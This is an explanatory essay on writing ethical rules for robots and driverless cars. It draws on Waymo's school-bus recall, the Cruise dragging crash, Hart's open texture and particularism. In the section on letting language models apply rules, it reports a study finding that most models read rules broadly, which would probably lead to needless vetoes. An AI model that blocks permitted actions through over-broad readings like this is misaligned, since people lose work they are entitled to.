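A readiness score can hide a disagreement about values. A military lawyer and a family in the apartment building might watch the same simulated strike and disagree about whether it should pass. DARPA gives each principle a separate level, so a weapon's high level for traceability can't make up for a low one for governability. Arkin and Wagner's group also keeps law and ethics separate. These separations deal with part of the problem, but each level still combines many measurements, and someone has to choose their weights.

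Akintunde and colleagues give an example with explicit weights, in which blocking an ambulance scores −1, damaging another car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. A car passes the test if its action scores within a set tolerance of the best one available.

Suppose that the car can make way only by scraping another car, and it stays where it is. Scraping would have scored −0.5 and staying scored −1, so the car fails unless the tolerance is at least 0.5. If it could make way only by hitting a pedestrian, staying put would be the best action and it would pass. Rating damage to a car at −1.5 would change the first verdict to a pass, even with the same simulation results.

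The researchers' remedy is to let groups such as hospital staff, car owners or residents each build their own set of values and test the same system against it. Each group sees a selection of passed and failed runs and marks the verdicts it rejects, and the software adjusts that group's values to fit. The process ends when the group agrees with the verdicts, whether or not the system passes.

Akintunde and colleagues do not try to settle disagreements between groups, so a buyer would get several scorecards and have to choose between them. The scorecards would show which scenarios divide people, which is more useful than an average. The framework is an initial proposal, with no experiment to show that ordinary people can correct a set of values in this way.

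### Checking the mission before the simulation

Testing a sample of simulated runs cannot rule out every nonzero violation rate, but a logical check of a written plan can cover every path through it. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, with others from the defence company Raytheon, developed such a check for unmanned naval vehicles and describe it in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022).

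In one design, a mission is a flow chart of goals, such as "search this area". Each goal has one exit for success, one for final failure, and one for when the vehicle is about to break an ethical constraint. The failure and constraint exits can lead to different next steps, because a vehicle whose engine has died may need to abort the mission, while one about to break a constraint may need to consult its commander.

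Software translates the chart into formal logic and looks for any path on which a vehicle breaks a constraint. It can also check that at least one path might achieve the goals, which catches missions that obey the constraints only because they cannot succeed. The team has its own simulator for missions written in this form. Its approach grew out of two decades of work that included sea trials with two unmanned submarines.

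The proof depends on a line in the mission file stating that the vehicle can identify an approaching breach. Brutzman and colleagues assume this ability instead of testing it, so a submarine that cannot tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat may pass the check. The logic also treats missing information as unknown, not false, so when a restriction requires something the file doesn't mention, the software may infer that it exists. The team was looking for a replacement without this behaviour.

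### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's record with school buses shows how a corrected rule can perform on the road. In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing. From September 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes drove past buses with their red lights flashing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the problem to a conflict between two requirements. The car should stay stopped for a school bus, but it should also avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. While waiting, a car could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The report doesn't describe a separate validator, but any validator with badly ranked rules could make the same error.

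The existing requirement about priority vehicles became harmful only when a software release, widely installed in mid-September, changed how the car predicted what others were about to do. Test results from before that release were therefore no longer evidence about this behaviour, although neither requirement had changed. The safety engineer Phil Koopman makes a similar point in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* about Waymo's more than 100 million miles of driving, most of it with other versions of the software.

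Waymo traces the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then went on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports about a car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car had come out of a side street and turned across the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off.

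Waymo's engineers found the conflict in October. Their fix stopped the car from putting the duty to clear the way above the duty to stay stopped. The same release also made other changes to how cars behave around school buses. After validation described in the report as "successful", Waymo installed the release between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

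### After the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations in November after Waymo told it about the update, according to Carrier Management (2025). These are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars may not have received it yet. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

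In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. Four hours of tests could not have established much, because even 100 passes without a violation would leave an upper bound of 3% on the violation rate, and only for a car park without children or traffic.

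A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles. A simulated test in which the remote assistant always answers correctly would never produce this failure.

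Koopman argues that the recall's explanation was incomplete from the start, because in many of the videos the car never visibly stops or slows. If he is right, reranking two requirements could have fixed only some of the cases. He is a critic of the company, but NHTSA's account of the Atlanta incident also seems to describe a car that failed to stop rather than one that waited and then moved off.

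By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

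Violations continued after the fix, but it may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and roughly nine school months passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If, to use invented numbers, there were 20 incidents before the fix and 27 after, most would have come after it, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public and that opening an inquiry is not a finding against the company.

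Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but citations are another proxy. They require a camera or a witness, and the period includes the summer holidays. NHTSA's definition of the problem is also broader than the recall's. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers passing a bus that is only preparing to load children, for example when its stop arm has just begun to move. A test that checked only whether cars remain stopped while the arm is out would miss this.

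Comparisons with human drivers have the same denominator problem. Koopman divides Austin's 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars and gets 12%, compared with roughly 1% for the city's human drivers. However, a robotaxi is on the road for far more of the day than a private car and presumably meets more buses, so violations per encounter would be a fairer measure. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and for every simulation it had run on the problem. The recall report contains neither, so it does not show how many simulated buses, if any, the fix had to stop for before Waymo installed it.

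## Situations the rules did not foresee

In all these designs, somebody writes the rules before the robot meets the situation. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule forbidding vehicles in a park to explain why rules written in advance cannot settle every case. The rule clearly covers cars and motorcycles, but it is less clear whether it covers the skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances that *Speaking of Language* (2026) mentions in its discussion of legal interpretation. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and he called the mixture of the two "open texture".

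Redefining a rule's terms changes which cases are hard to decide but does not eliminate them, as *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out in applying Hart's theory to AI. If the council changes "vehicle" to "motor vehicle", it lets bicycles into the park but bans electric wheelchairs. Hart also saw a deeper problem in that the council has not finished deciding what it wants. It banned vehicles because it preferred quiet to traffic, but when a child arrives with an electric toy car, it has to choose between quiet and the child's fun, a choice it had never considered.

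A rule can give the wrong result even when its wording clearly applies. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists a war-memorial tank among the doubtful cases, an example that goes back to Hart's critic Lon Fuller, who imagined a military truck on a pedestal. The truck is obviously a vehicle, and Fuller's point was that people have to know the rule's purpose to see that it shouldn't apply. The hospital robot that waits outside a closed curtain around an empty bed is likewise following a rule where it serves no purpose.

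A court can leave a doubtful question open until somebody brings a case, and its decision then guides later cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* argues that such precedents gradually turn a few general rules into a fairly complete specification. A validator cannot wait, because its perception software classifies a half-drawn curtain as "open" or "closed" within milliseconds. The people who labelled the training pictures have in effect already settled the doubtful cases, probably without knowing that a privacy rule would depend on their labels.

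### Exceptions run out too

The obvious remedy is to add exceptions. The mealtime rule in De Sanctis and colleagues' care robot already has three. When a patient is not ready for a meal, the robot normally reminds them to eat. If they are asleep, it wakes them gently and alerts a nurse if they do not wake within five minutes. If they are in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse. If a patient in REM sleep is also at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse.

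The rules do not cover a patient who is fasting before an operation, so the robot would remind them to eat. Somebody could add an exception for fasting, but it might not fit a patient who may eat again because the surgeon has postponed the operation, or a fasting diabetic patient whose blood sugar is falling. Each exception is itself a general rule, and it is unclear exactly which cases it covers.

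The number of combinations also grows quickly. The care robot's nine rules have 23 clauses. If each clause had its own yes-or-no condition, there would be 2^23, or more than 8 million, combinations. Many could never occur, such as a person being both awake and in REM sleep, but the rest would still be too many for a panel of nurses to review.

A rule can also refer only to what the system can detect and do. An exception for patients fasting before surgery is useless until somebody connects the robot to the surgery list. No similar data source would show that a patient agreed to share their data only because a relative was standing over them, so the robot records consent and the consent rule permits the sharing.

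When a situation falls into a gap like these, no rule applies, so the care robot's enforcer treats it as acceptable.

### The case for a complete ethics

Vanderelst and Winfield think designers can avoid much of this by writing a small, specialised ethics. Because a robot has a limited range of movements, limited senses and usually one job, they argue that it should be possible to guarantee good behaviour within those limits. Defining a good driver, for example, should be easier than defining a good person. Ideally the rules would be complete, giving a definite evaluation of every outcome the robot can predict.

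That kind of completeness is easy to achieve and guarantees little. The formula in their own Ethical Layer scores any distance from danger, so it always produces a decision. When they added a second person to the experiment, it still produced one, which was to save the slower walker.

Giving a robot fewer actions doesn't reduce the number of situations in which it has to choose between them. A robot that can only drive or stop may still have to choose in front of a fire exit, a fainting visitor or a guide dog. Limited senses do shorten the list of situations the robot can tell apart, but only because different situations look the same to it. A robot with only a laser scanner could have a complete set of rules for everything it senses and would still treat a nurse and a coat stand the same way.

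The argument is strongest for a restricted workplace, such as a fenced warehouse where the operator controls what comes in. Driving is a poor example because anyone and anything can enter a street. Drawing on Censi and colleagues' work on rulebooks, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) say in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* that adapting a driverless car to one place would need nearly 200 rules, ranked in several ways.

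Vanderelst and Winfield also claim that an internal simulator can predict results correctly even for inputs the robot has never encountered. They accept that people are too variable for a designer to program a response to every condition. They argue that a designer with a simulator doesn't have to list every hazard beforehand, because the robot models hazards as they arise.

Simulation copes with new combinations of familiar things, but much less well with new things. A robot that has never seen a trolley roll towards someone on crutches can still predict the collision if its simulator includes rolling objects and people who move slowly. If the trolley is carrying an oxygen cylinder and the simulator has no model of cylinders, the robot will predict a bump but miss the greater danger. Simulation also doesn't determine what counts as harm. A simulator can predict that the robot will be standing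 beside a grieving family in ten seconds, but someone must still write the rule for whether that is harmful.

### Does a reason always count the same way?

Some philosophers doubt that any finite set of moral rules could be right, even with perfect senses and unlimited time to write it. This view is called particularism, and its best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy, who wrote *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). In one of his examples, you borrow a book from someone, which is normally a reason to return it to them, but then learn that they stole it from a library. On Dancy's view, your having borrowed it from them is now no reason at all to return it to them, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one.

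The same consideration can even count for an action in one situation and against it in another. When a patient asks a robot for a tablet, the request normally counts in favour of bringing it. If the patient took the same sedative ten minutes ago and has forgotten, the request counts against bringing it. An "unless" clause can deal with that case, but a particularist expects there will always be another exception.

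Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have several replies. W. D. Ross held that considerations such as keeping a promise always count in the same direction, although others can outweigh them. A generalist can also describe the reason more fully, as having borrowed the book from its rightful owner, and claim that this reason counts everywhere. Dancy would answer that ownership is a background condition that lets the reason count, not part of the reason itself. The fuller description may also need to be amended again if the rightful owner wants the book back in order to burn it.

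Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the cases must share some pattern. That is encouraging for anyone training a model on judged cases, though the pattern might be far too complicated to write down as rules. GenEth, the program that derives principles from ethicists' verdicts, is generalist, because each of its duties always counts in the same direction. A particularist would predict that GenEth will never stop prompting for new features to tell cases apart.

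Brad Hooker objects to particularism on more practical grounds. People need to be able to rely on one another, and it is hard to rely on someone who decides each case without principles. Predictability matters even more in a hospital robot, because staff pushing a bed around a corner need to know what it will do. A validator can be worth having even if its rules aren't moral truths, as long as it prevents more harm than it causes. Particularism is therefore a weak argument against having rules, though it does give designers good reason to expect the rules to fail somewhere and to prepare for it.

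### Narrower domains and broader rules

Engineers can keep a robot out of situations that nobody has considered by limiting the conditions in which it may operate. They call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which for a car might be certain streets, speeds, hours and weather. The school district in Austin was asking for a narrower domain when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

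Restricting the domain works to the extent that the operator controls what enters it. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed an investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, and in each the car had tried to avoid the person and failed. The limits of a domain are also unclear. If a rule bans driving in heavy rain, someone has to decide when rain counts as heavy and what a car should do if the rain gets worse while it is carrying a passenger.

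The opposite approach is to write a general rule and let an AI model judge how it applies. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) offers some support for this approach. In the study, language models judged whether people in short stories had broken a rule. Their answers, like human answers, depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, so such a model might judge that the ban on vehicles shouldn't cover Fuller's truck. Changing the instructions or the answer scale shifted the verdicts but not this pattern.

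Different models apply the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge scenarios under 56 rules from an AI constitution. For 20 of those rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the scenarios. Most of the models tended to read rules broadly by default, which would probably lead to more needless vetoes when the rule is a prohibition. A hospital that replaces one model with another may therefore change what its rules forbid without changing their wording. Strong models can also get a case wrong. *Speaking of Language* reports that the leading models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question is phrased, but still sometimes give implausible yes-or-no answers.

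Having the model write the missing rule, as in Sermanet and colleagues' auto-amending, produces more text to interpret.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

A robot might instead detect that a situation is unfamiliar and switch to a simple fallback behavior. Its software can compare current sensor data with the data its developers used, or its predictions with what happens next, and trigger the fallback if the mismatch is large enough.

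Because unfamiliar situations are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose that one delivery in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary deliveries. These numbers are invented, and the detector's accuracy is a generous assumption. Over 10,000 deliveries, the detector gives about 100 false alarms and one true one. If the fallback is to stop, and one stop in 50 blocks something important, the false alarms cause about two blockages for every unfamiliar situation the detector catches.

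Real stops also cause harm. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) covers another investigation of Cruise, into cars that braked suddenly or became stuck. NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking, not all of them inappropriate, and concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. None of the stuck cars it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, but it judged that the risk depended heavily on where the car was.

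A fallback is also a rule. It has conditions, it relies on perception, and its designers chose it for situations they had in mind. The main difference is that it takes over after something has gone wrong, when the robot's information is least reliable.

### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then pulled over, which was its fallback, and dragged her along the road as it did so. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator as part of a commissioned report.

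| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again in order to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car |
| 5.8 | The car detects that its wheels are turning unequally and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

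Cruise's software had two main responses to a collision. After a serious collision, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less serious one, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane, out of traffic. The choice depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side.

The software handled uncertainty about the first question cautiously, treating anything that was not a vehicle, including an object it could not classify, as a person. Exponent therefore found that the car's trouble recognising the pedestrian did not affect its choice of response. The software had no equally cautious default for where the impact had happened. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. It classed a side impact as less serious, so the car pulled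 over. A rule to assume a frontal impact whenever the position was uncertain would probably have kept the car still.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have obeyed the pull-over rule by not moving. But its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it searched for a place to stop.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. The car detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped, without recognising that someone was underneath. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. This is decent evidence for monitors that react to a mismatch without identifying its cause, although this one reacted four seconds after the car had started to move.

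Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is sensible after many failures, since a car stopped in a live lane may be hit by another. It was a terrible response here, and the car had information that something was badly wrong. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

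Whether anyone could have foreseen the crash depends on how specifically one describes it. Koopman reports that Cruise's staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to keep track of the pedestrian throughout the crash. Few people would have written a rule for a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle. But a collision that leaves someone under the car is easy to imagine, and a rule for it would not need to mention how they got there. The best argument for writing fallbacks in general terms is that kinds of situation are much easier to foresee than particular events.

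Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software. It told NHTSA that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. This is equivalent to rerunning the failed scenario, and it does not show how the new version would have handled a cyclist trapped under the rear of the car. Cruise later gave up its robotaxi business, so that question was never answered on public roads.

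Revising a rule after a failure also depends on someone reporting it. Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### Asking a person

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona, who could help its cars, connected to this one within five seconds of the impact. By then it had been moving again for up to three seconds. It had stopped for only a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have answered a request for help before it moved, even if it had sent one. Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should need permission from its remote staff to move.

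That rule would have prevented the dragging. It would need an exception for a car that is on fire or stopped on a railway crossing, and it would have to specify what the car should do if the connection fails. It also depends on the person getting the right information and understanding it. In Austin, a Waymo car sent a query about a school bus and received the wrong answer.

Others also need to know what the person learns. According to notes of later interviews in the report Cruise commissioned, one remote operator had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Most of the company learned about the dragging from an engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

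In hospitals, the person a robot calls is usually a nurse. Four of the care robot's nine rules require it to call or inform one in some circumstances. Each call is reasonable, but a nurse who gets dozens in a shift will start to approve the robot's requests without considering them.

### Preferences within the law

Everyone agrees about what the car should have done in the Cruise case, but people sometimes disagree even when they have all the facts, and then more foresight would not produce a rule that suits them all. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose that developers stop trying to settle such questions in advance. They use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard ethics" and "soft ethics". Hard ethics consists of legal and safety requirements, which stay fixed. For soft ethics, which covers the choices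 that the law leaves open, the system would learn people's preferences while operating and negotiate between them.

Their example is a drone that monitors wildlife. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law forbids it from flying below 30 metres. A conservation agency wants pictures from 50 metres or lower, and residents want it to stay above 90 metres over their gardens. No height satisfies both, but a negotiation could include other things the two sides care about. The residents might accept 50 metres on weekday mornings if the camera is off above their houses.

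Developers would then write rules about how the system collects preferences, detects conflicts and updates itself, instead of rules about height. They would still need foresight, but the task may be easier because they would only have to anticipate the kinds of disagreement, not the results.

Autili and colleagues present a research agenda without a working system, and they leave serious questions open. They ask how software can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it, and how it can include those who are affected but don't take part. A resident who complains every day may get more of what they want than one who never hears about the drone, and birds can't give feedback. The limits that the proposal treats as fixed are also open to interpretation, because many laws require "reasonable" care and the two sides disagree about what is reasonable above a garden.

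Ramanayake and Nallur let the owner adjust the robot's character instead. In their simulation, an elderly resident confirms a reminder to take medicine but doesn't take it. The robot can report this to a care worker, record it, or remind the resident again. Its rules require a report. How readily it departs from a rule depends on three settings: the weight it gives to the resident's wellbeing, the weight it gives to their autonomy, and how much risk it accepts. It may depart from a rule only if the result fits those settings and agrees with a library of cases judged by an expert.

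With autonomy set high, the robot could just make a note of a missed vitamin tablet. Requiring support from both the setting and the case library is a sensible precaution, because the setting alone could allow too much. The library is the weak point. A single care practitioner judged its cases, and the software retrieves the ones most similar to the present situation, even when none are much like it. Unless the designers also limit how different a retrieved case may be, the robot will treat an unforeseen situation as a variation on a familiar one.

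### Who may change a rule

If a robot's character can be adjusted, someone has to decide who may adjust it. A worried daughter might turn the wellbeing setting up so that the robot reports every tablet her father misses, while he would turn it down. The simplest principle is that people may change rules that mainly affect themselves. A patient can decide whether the robot may come behind their curtain, but the hospital should decide how fast it drives past other people. Neither can relax a legal requirement.

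The principle doesn't cover every situation. For example, the father may no longer understand what he is refusing. Some rules also change without anyone deciding to change them. If remote assistants always tell a stuck car to go around the obstacle, and developers train the next version on those answers, the answers in effect become a rule for the car.

Earlier designs differ in how easily people can change the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield's rules are permanent, Arkin requires permission from two people, and De Sanctis and colleagues let the people concerned reopen the rules at any stage. De Sanctis and colleagues add that a robot should switch behaviour only when it is in a stable state, so its instructions for lifting a patient could not be changed while it is holding one.

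One compromise is to let one person make a robot more cautious immediately but require wider approval to make it less cautious. Arkin's override works this way. This suits a weapon, which does no direct harm by not firing, better than a car or a care robot, for which no single action is always cautious. For example, a rule that made every car stay put after a collision would have spared the pedestrian in San Francisco further injury, but it would also keep a car on a railway crossing if it was hit there.
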